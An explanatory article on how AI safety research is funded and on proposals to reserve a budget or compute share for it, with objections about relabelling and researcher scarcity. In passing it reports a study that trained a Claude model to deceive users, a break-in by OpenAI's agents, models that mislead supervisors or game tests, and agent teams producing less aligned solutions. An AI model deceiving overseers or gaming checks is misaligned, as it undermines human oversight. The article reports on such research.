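# Funding AI safety research: reserved budget shares, prizes and advance market commitments

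## Who pays for AI safety research, and why it may be underfunded

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause serious harm through accidents or misuse. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Since 2023, researchers, companies and economists have argued over how much money safety research should get and how best to pay for it.

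Capability research includes training a larger model on more data and finding ways for a model to answer the same question with less computation. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (July 2023) describes a safety research project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude that deceives its users on purpose. It would have a public goal that users knew about and a private one that they did not (to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible), and his team would then see which training techniques removed the deception. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a programme page from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, lists another safety project, on defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read.

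Some work serves both safety and commercial goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well. This training makes the model more useful to paying customers and better at refusing dangerous requests. Two honest accountants could therefore report quite different safety budgets for the same company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) argues that enforcement faces a related problem, because an outsider can detect and count the chips a company uses but has a much harder time telling which of them are used for safety research.

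### Money, staff and compute

AI companies, governments and philanthropies are the main funders of AI safety research. They can contribute money, staff time or compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run AI models.

AI companies have their own models, and the leading ones do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to Schmidt Sciences. Governments mostly give grants, though some also offer other support. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants, access to compute and mentoring from the institute's scientists. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the project has £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of less than £500,000 each. Its backers also include OpenAI, Microsoft,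 Anthropic and several philanthropies, so a single grant can combine money from government, companies and philanthropies.

Philanthropies give mainly money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found Skype, fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The same article reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to scientists and universities, though for science in general.

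Philanthropic money is less independent of the industry than it looks. The nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, names Coefficient Giving as its funder and reports that the next wave of such giving depends on AI companies selling their shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth riding on AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would shrink the companies' own safety budgets and the donors' at the same time. (One person who commented on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, since the money would also be less needed in that world.)

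Sources of funding differ by country. China has hundreds of billionaires but almost no independent money for AI safety, because its charity rules make independent organisations hard to fund. As a result, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, the government leads, and some firms try to sell safety as a service.

Compute needs a budget of its own because a company cannot quickly turn cash into chips. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, lists $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 30 June 2026, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Yet customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had, and the company attributes its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s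 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The compute a company can use this month depends largely on contracts it signed a year or more ago, and all its teams share it. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". An hour of chip time used for a safety experiment can't also be used to serve customers or train the next model, however much cash the company has. A safety team could have the money to pay fifty researchers and still have to wait for chips. Promising safety a share of money is therefore different from promising it a share of compute, and a company could keep one promise while breaking the other.

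Skilled researchers are also scarce, so doubling the salary budget does not double the number of people able to do the work. Safety research competes with model development for these researchers as well as for money and compute, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes in its account of the same prospectus.

### Why a company may spend too little

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the fullest step-by-step argument that private companies will underspend on safety. All three worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when they wrote it. They begin with an ideal market, in which buyers know how safe each product is and will pay more for a safer one, and a company that sells an unsafe product loses sales, damages its reputation and faces lawsuits. A company in that market would spend the right amount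 on safety out of self-interest. They then list the ways in which AI companies' situation differs, and argue that these differences lead to underspending.

Much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who never bought it. With AI, the outsiders may be more numerous and harder to identify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions people whose likeness someone else turns into sexual images with an AI tool, though they were never the AI company's customers. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what one reads online, are so diffuse that no court could assign them to one company, and future generations cannot sue at all.

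Companies also have less financial reason than society does to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A hypothetical $10 million research project might reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance that a company's systems cause $100 billion of damage. The expected saving to society would be $100 million, ten times the cost. But if losing $5 billion would bankrupt the company, its own expected saving would be only $5 million, so it would not fund the project for profit alone. This gap is largest for the worst outcomes, because the company's loss stops growing once it is bankrupt.

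The externality argument shows only that a company gives too little weight to harm to others when it decides how to build its systems. It does not show that there is too much AI research overall, or what the right ratio of safety to capability work would be. A company also fails to capture much of the good that its products do, so by the same reasoning society may want more capability research than the market provides.

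Rivals can also copy what safety research finds. Suppose five companies face the same danger, and any of them could use the result of the $10 million project once it was published. The project would save them $25 million in total, which more than covers its cost, but each company would still save only $5 million, so each does best to wait for another to pay. Such a finding is close to what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep from people who have not paid. A company that funded the project could keep the finding secret, but the other four would then go on building dangerous systems, and society would lose most of the value.

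Capability findings also leak to rivals, but a company can usually sell a better model for some months before the others catch up, while a better understanding of a rare disaster brings in little revenue in that time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, adds that exploratory research has high upfront costs and uncertain results, and concludes that such safety research is probably undersupplied. Schmidt Sciences gives much the same reason for its grants and calls basic advances in the field a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats how well that label fits as an open question and looks to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons.

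Testing also takes time, and a company that releases its model later may lose customers to one that did not wait. Askell and colleagues describe how this pressure can lead every company to cut its safety work. One company does so to move faster, which improves its expected position in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others do the same. They end up in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier products, and each would have preferred that none of them had made the cuts.

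Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, point out that the company released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in favour of pacing the industry's progress. This suggests that a company which says publicly that the race is too fast still finds it hard to slow down alone, though it doesn't show that anyone cut the safety work on that model.

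The race argument assumes that companies benefit from being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that they may not. Latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes, and in many markets they have done better. The three authors present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, and they assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe. They also point out that drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet the industry has not raced to the bottom on safety. They think this is because regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If they are right, the shortfall in AI results from weak institutions and could shrink as those institutions improve.

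Most of this is theory, with some evidence from other industries. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for safety spending, though it describes the returns on that spending as unclear.

### Where the market does pay

Some safety work makes AI models easier to sell. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and the company predicts in its prospectus that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but a formal argument supports his claim, at least for everyday failures.

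*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so safety training lowers the agency's costs. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then decides how much further training to pay for.

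Unlike in the race, competition here pushes the agencies towards more safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it earns its return on safety only through the access fee, and bargaining gives it only part of the gain.

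Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, which largely reconciles his conclusions with those of Askell and colleagues. Competition helps when a failure hurts the paying customer, because safety is then a selling point. If the failure hurts somebody else, or happens once and on a vast scale, safety mostly adds cost and delay.

Similarly, the threat of court-ordered damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm to people who could sue and win, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Insurance could strengthen these incentives somewhat, since insurers that pay for accidents have their own reason to reduce them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests making insurance compulsory for the most advanced developers. If these companies had to insure through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, they would in effect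 jointly pay for safety research that none of them would buy alone. This is a proposal, though, so it is weaker evidence of what insurers do now than of what they might do.

The shortfall therefore depends on the kind of safety research. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers or inventing a refund policy. They have weaker reasons to prevent misuse that hurts third parties, and the weakest reasons to fund basic research into rare and very large failures.

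### Ways of paying, and three positions

A reserved share is a fixed minimum fraction of a budget, or of compute, that must go to one purpose. Push funding is money a funder pays for effort before anyone knows the results, such as a grant or a salary. Pull funding is money a funder promises in advance and pays only when someone delivers a stated result. An inducement prize is a sum a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product, or subsidise purchases of it, once someone supplies one that meets a stated specification.

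People who accept that safety research is underfunded still disagree about the remedy. Some would reserve a fixed share of AI research budgets for it, and the best-known proposal asks companies and public funders to set aside at least a third. A rule that bound every company would also mean that a company lost less ground by moving slowly, since no rival could gain by skipping safety work. Opponents reply that no single fraction suits every company and every year, and that a target is easy to meet on paper by counting work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as RLHF. Others would pay for results through prizes and advance market commitments, which would give safety research the buyer it now lacks, provided that someone can define a successful result in advance.

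## The proposals to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety

On 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, 24 researchers released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The short paper asked "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into ensuring safety and ethical use. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the group included three winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen leading AI academics. It also included Gillian Hadfield, who had argued jointly with Askell and Brundage in 2019 that companies will underspend on safety.

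Much of the proposal's weight comes from the people who signed it. Under an online copy of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one co-author praised it as the work of top academics from China and the West "with no participation from industry". This was somewhat overstated, as some of the authors later declared industry ties. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. Most of the group worked at universities, but academics also stand to gain if public funders spend more on safety research.

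### The case for a large share

The argument starts from how fast AI capabilities are growing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a revised version published in *Science* in May 2024, estimates that investment in training the most advanced models triples every year, and that technology companies have enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. AI systems already help to write software and design chips, which speeds up further progress. The paper doesn't predict when AI will outperform people across many critical fields, but it argues that society should prepare for the possibility that this happens within this decade or the next.

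Bengio and colleagues argue that much of safety will not improve along with capability, which makes this growth more worrying. A more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in the way people supervise it, for example by producing a false answer that convinces the person who checks it. Some kinds of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improve as models get larger, while others stay the same or get worse. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these problems need their own research because training bigger models will not solve them.

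They also think that few people are doing this research, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They reason that more work may bring progress on problems that have had little attention. They admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but they want to start early because they think the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They point out that climate change took decades to get a serious response, and that there may not be decades to respond to AI.

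Competition between companies is a further reason to reserve a third of budgets for safety. Without better safety methods, a developer has to choose between risking an unsafe system and falling behind rivals who will take that risk. Research that made safe systems cheaper to build would make this choice easier. If safety stays too difficult, the authors expect that governments will need "extreme governance measures" to stop companies from cutting corners. Anyone who accepts this should compare the cost of a reserved third with the cost of those measures, as well as with the capability research the money could have bought.

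The argument also supports reserving a share rather than a fixed sum. Suppose safety research gets $100 million a year, and capability spending starts at $1 billion and triples annually. After two years capability spending is $9 billion, and safety funding has fallen from a tenth of capability spending to a ninetieth. A reserved share would have grown with the budget without further negotiation.

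A company that reserves a third of its AI research budget for safety must spend at least 50 cents on safety for every dollar it spends on capabilities. A company with an R&D budget of $10 billion, of which 2% goes to safety, could reach that share by moving about $3.1 billion from capability research to safety research. This would cut its capability research by roughly a third and slow the company down. It could instead keep its capability spending at $9.8 billion and add $4.7 billion of new money for safety, which would cost its shareholders more but need not slow the company. Because the proposals allow either option, both people who want slower AI progress and people who only want more safety research can support them.

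### What the money could pay for

"Safety and ethical use" covers more than safety research alone. The 2023 version lists five research problems: overseeing models that may mislead their supervisors, robustness, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous capabilities, and failures that are so far only theoretical. The 2024 version lists nine. The additions include research on reducing bias and building in the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and tools to defend society against AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyberattacks and biological threats.

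A company could therefore count work on a fairer hiring tool or a detector for machine-written propaganda toward the third. Both may be worth paying for, but neither helps people keep control of a very capable system, which is the danger the paper describes at greatest length. Reserving a third for this wide category is a weaker demand than reserving a third for technical safety research.

The revision also expanded the stated purpose of the money from "ensuring safety and ethical use" in 2023 to include "addressing the above R&D challenges" in 2024, which gives an auditor at least a list to check projects against. The paper does not specify who the auditor would be. For companies, the third is a request, because it appears in the discussion of research, apart from the measures the paper proposes that governments enforce, such as incident reporting, outside audits and legal liability for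 foreseeable harm.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) suggests that government support could include prizes and advance market commitments as well as ordinary grants. It presents these as ways to spend the reserved money, so people who want a fixed share and people who want to pay for results are not always rivals.

### Why a third?

Neither version of the paper includes a calculation behind the one-third figure. The 2024 version cites only one source for the call, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. Such a list is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't establish how much more.

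The closest thing to an explanation for the one-third share is a phrase in both versions, that safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". A third is only loosely comparable. If all R&D is either safety or capability research, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities, and equal funding would take half the budget. A third would match capability funding only if another third went to work that can't be classed as either. This is possible, since some work, such as RLHF, serves both aims, but neither version gives this as the reason for choosing a third.

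The figure of a third is best read as a judgement about scale, since someone who accepted every step of the argument could still defend 15% or 50%. The two dozen signatories thought that safety should be one of the main things an AI research budget pays for, and "a third" is a memorable way to say so. They included computer scientists, a historian, a psychologist and scholars of law and public policy, so the figure also had to be one they could all endorse.

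The exact target starts to matter when a company's spending gets close to it, or when a legislator wants to write it into law. If a company now gives safety 2% of its research budget, it would have to spend five times as much to reach 10% and about seventeen times as much to reach a third. It would need to expand quickly under either target, and reaching even the lower one would take some time. The estimate of 1–3% doesn't show how close companies are, because it is based on publications, not spending.

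The 2024 version is more cautious than the 2023 version but keeps the same one-third share. The 2023 paper says that society "can and must pursue research breakthroughs", while the 2024 abstract acknowledges a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. More doubt about whether research will work could justify spending less, because the money may achieve nothing, or more, because the problem may be harder than it looked. Since the share didn't change, it looks more like a rule of thumb than an estimate.

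### Fixing the spending or fixing the result

Several of the paper's authors had just attended the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which brought together scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, a country house in England, from 18 to 20 October 2023. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names its conveners as Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. All four signed the paper, which came out four days after the meeting ended. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, credits the Ditchley statement to 19 people, six of whom also co-wrote the paper.

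The conveners also made a demand that works quite differently from a reserved share. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell said that developers who could not do so should not be able to build or deploy them. Both remarks appear in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

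Under a rule like this, a company that wants to train a model must first spend whatever it costs to demonstrate safety, which might be 5% of its research budget if the problem is easy and 60% if it is hard. A reserved share instead fixes how much the company spends, without requiring it to show that its system is safe. If regulators could reliably tell whether a company had shown this, they would have little need for a reserved share.

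Probably the best reason for asking for both reserved safety funding and safety cases is that developers can't yet show that very capable systems are safe. Bengio and colleagues want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. They also say that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A regulator who demanded a convincing safety case for a very capable system today might be demanding something that nobody knows how to write. The reserved money would pay for the research needed to write one, and once that research was done, the argument for a fixed share would be weaker.

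Participants in the third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, asked for research on techniques that would let states check the safety claims of AI developers and of other states. According to IT-Online, they wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund this work so that it would be independent and credible. A reserved share of company budgets does not offer that independence, because a company that spends a third of its R&D money on its own safety research still chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. Outside funding may therefore be more useful for checking a company's claims, even if the sum is smaller.

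Zhang said afterwards that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source for their policies (quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). He helped found the dialogues, so this is a participant's view of their influence. He was also referring to the statements in general, not to any spending commitment.

### From budgets to compute

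The 2026 proposals are mostly about compute. OpenAI had pledged a share of its compute to safety in 2023, and the idea came back when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing, or "pacing", the most advanced AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its forecasts of AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation.

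One of the group's proposals would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, either in its own laboratories or by donating it to nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group offers 70% and 25% as examples and says that its ideas came out of about a week of brainstorming, so the 25% has no firmer basis than the proposed third.

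Although 25% is less than a third, this proposal demands far more. Its base is all of a company's compute, including the part that serves customers. Of the 30% that remains for research, five-sixths would go to safety. The scenario in Gan's model shows the difference. Gan assumes a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Reserving a third of research compute for safety would raise the safety share to about 18% of the total and cut capability research by about a quarter, if customers kept what they had. The two minimums together would cut it by nine-tenths. (These are the assumptions of a scenario and not measurements of a real company.)

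The two proposals also have different aims. Bengio and colleagues want more safety research and would let capability research go as fast as the remaining budget allows. The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research and use the freed chips for safety research and serving customers. It notes that the customer minimum alone would slow frontier progress. The customer minimum also lets companies keep earning revenue, which should make the policy easier for them to accept.

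### Publication as a way of enforcing the share

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most work will be a mixture of the two and the company will know more about it than they do. It proposes making companies publish what they do with the reserved compute, an idea it credits to Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for all of that research but share the benefit with every competitor, so the same public-good problem that discourages safety research would discourage cheating. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

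Requiring companies to publish everything, however, could push the reserved compute towards work on outdated systems. Safety researchers often learn most from experiments on a company's real production systems, but a company will not want to use its best code in an experiment if it must then publish that code. The group therefore proposes to start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors would see the full records. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, regulators would raise the minimum to something like 25%.

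In Gan's scenario the company already gives safety 5%, so the first step would require no extra compute and would mainly test whether the publication rules work. The AI Futures Project also considers an alternative in which companies keep their results private, and auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much it helps the company's own models. The project calls this competitive with its preferred design, which suggests it is not very sure that publication is the better approach.

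It also does not expect safety research to be fully separate from capability research. When it models the effect of the two minimums, it assumes that the 25% spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of direct capability research would, which doubles the effective amount of capability research from 5% to 10%.

The customer minimum needs its own rules, because an outside firm could rent a company's models, use them to generate training data, and sell the data back. Part of the 70% meant for customers would then serve capability research. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers.

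### When the share should begin

Bengio and colleagues attach no condition to their proposal to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, they recommend regulatory rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. The difference is reasonable, because a restriction can wait until there is something dangerous to restrict, while research has to begin years earlier if its results are to be ready by then.

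The AI Futures Project ties its strict version to a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030, which is partly why they disagree about whether strict limits would be useful today. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Slowing down early might use up some of that lead, but they are less sure of this if US security is poor and improving, because going at full speed could let China steal very capable models. They all support some moderate pacing now, to learn how to do it, and recommend a trial safety minimum of 5–20%.

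They do not think a fixed share is the best policy in the long run. A constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but they would prefer that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. A fixed share also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model that it has caught misbehaving. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. But they think a compute share is easier to verify and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes. Bengio and colleagues similarly want companies to show that risks are acceptable, and ask for a reserved share while nobody can do that well.

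The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes a more cautious proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would have the government first define thresholds at which AI systems that automate AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could respond by serving more customers, without spending more on safety.

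| Proposer | Date | Share for safety | Base | Addressee | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023, revised May 2024 | At least one third, including ethical use | AI R&D budget | Major technology companies and public funders | None |
| AI Futures Project, trial version | 2026 | 5–20% | All of a company's compute | US government and frontier AI companies | None |
| AI Futures Project, strict version | 2026 | 25%, with 70% for customers | All of a company's compute | US government, to bind frontier AI companies | Roughly the Automated Coder milestone |
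| Fist and colleagues | 2026 | Incentives to shift resources | Company resources | US government, to influence AI companies | A threshold for severe risk from automated AI research |

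## The case against a fixed share

Many objections to a reserved share come from people who want more safety research but doubt that fixing a fraction of the budget is a good way to get it.

### Relabelling

A company can meet a safety spending target on paper by relabelling, which means counting existing or mixed work as safety work. The company in the earlier example, with a $10 billion research budget, needs another $3.1 billion of safety work to reach a third. If it already spends that much on making its models follow instructions and get facts right, it can call those teams safety teams and meet the target without running any new experiments. Critics accused the US nanotechnology programme of much the same thing in the 2000s.

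In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) show how blurred the line between safety and capabilities research is. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on common safety benchmarks. If the correlation is close to 100%, the more capable model nearly always gets the better safety score, so a company could raise its safety score just by training a larger model.

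| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
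| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68%. By this standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. In one case, a bias test called BBQ included some questions with clear answers as a control, and Google DeepMind reported its models' scores on those questions as a safety result.

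Ren and colleagues blame public relations, the wish to please grantmakers, and the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research. A reserved share would add a stronger motive, because a company could save billions by stretching the definition.

The study is limited evidence about budgets because it covers benchmarks, not spending, and the models are now old. A high correlation also doesn't show that research in an area is useless. The Brier score, for example, is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across models, the score mostly tracks accuracy (a correlation of 96%), but researchers can still use it to tell which of two techniques improves a single model's calibration.

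This suggests a reply to the relabelling objection. An auditor could count a project as safety research only if it aims to improve safety at a given level of capability. Ren and colleagues propose a similar definition and ask the makers of new safety tests to publish each test's correlation with capability. Dan Hendrycks, one of Ren's co-authors, was also the lead author of the only source that Bengio and colleagues cite for their call for a one-third share, so someone can worry about relabelling and still want much more safety research.

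The rule would be hard to apply to some of the most important work. Ren and colleagues left out research on how models work inside and on hidden backdoors because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. An auditor would therefore have to judge such projects one by one. Ren and colleagues also found that researchers gradually stop using good measures. Early studies of how well image models handle corrupted pictures controlled for capability, but later studies stopped doing so.

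Abandoning the reserved share would not stop relabeling, since applicants for ordinary grants can also relabel their work as safety research. But companies have more incentive to relabel when their actual spending is further below the target. They would probably report their spending more honestly under a narrow definition with a 10% target than under "safety and ethical use" with a target of a third.

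### Too few people to spend the money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend well in a given period with the people, projects and grantmakers it has. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders and advisers. The first figure has since circulated widely, although Hazell says it took him 20 minutes and he has low confidence in it. He had just left Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, where he regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them.

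His former colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in their first year. He writes that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, put at about $3.7 billion each in January. That would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. The wealth estimate left out talks that reportedly valued the company at $350 billion. In February, Anthropic completed a funding round at a $380 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Staff have also promised shares. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates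 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to The Next Web. Only part of this will go to AI safety, but 1% a year would be $3.7 billion.

People who warn of a grantmaker shortage often have an interest in the matter. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs when he gave this warning. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, also warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that new money might take years to deploy, and it discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

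Some of Muehlhauser's readers were not convinced. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has made grants for another funder, named five organisations he thought could use an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient needed new staff to fund them. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want a wider mix of donors, may be waiting in a queue, or may have plans that are worthwhile but fall short of Coefficient's standard. His answer suggests that the shortage comes partly from Coefficient's selectivity. A less selective funder could spend faster, though it would probably fund more weak projects.

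Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there are only about 28 people working in AI safety for every grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the estimate left out many researchers, and that much of the job is finding founders for organisations that do not exist yet, which takes far longer than approving a renewal.

A company that funds its own laboratory doesn't need outside grantmakers, so the shortage of them matters mainly for the public funders covered by the one-third proposal. But a company still needs good researchers and good projects. The extra $3.1 billion in the example is about three times what Coefficient expects to direct to all its AI grants from its main donor in 2026. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, was surprised by how few excellent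 projects were ready for funding. Training more researchers also takes time. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay on how AI safety could grow quickly, cites a claim that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors.

Too much money can also do harm. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that donations for AI policy could provoke a backlash if they all go through the few existing advocacy groups. He is writing about politics, but a sudden rise in research funding could similarly entrench whichever agendas already have staff.

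One reply is that money builds capacity. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers whose first group had five fellows. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive as saying that MATS now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. But this is one of the funder's best results, so most grants will have achieved less, and the growth took years. The example is a better argument for a share that starts small and rises than for an immediate jump to a third.

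### Can AI agents do the research?

A newer reply is that AI agents can do some safety research, so a company could spend its reserved share on compute when it cannot find enough people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an early test in which agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Fist and Khan, the agents improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

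In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which tested whether agents could reduce ten known faults in models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and data, then improved them through repeated tests. They had to raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability. An auditor worried about relabelling would set a condition close to this.

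The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from them, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the human researchers'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

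This is good evidence that compute can replace some scarce researchers on faults that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in other kinds of safety research. The agents made progress by testing against a score, and no trusted score exists for some of the failures that most worry Bengio and colleagues, such as a model that misleads its supervisors without their noticing. People would still have to discover those failures, design the tests and check that the agents had not just learned to pass them. The results also come from a company testing its own product.

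In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A company that handed its safety research to such teams would therefore need people to supervise them.

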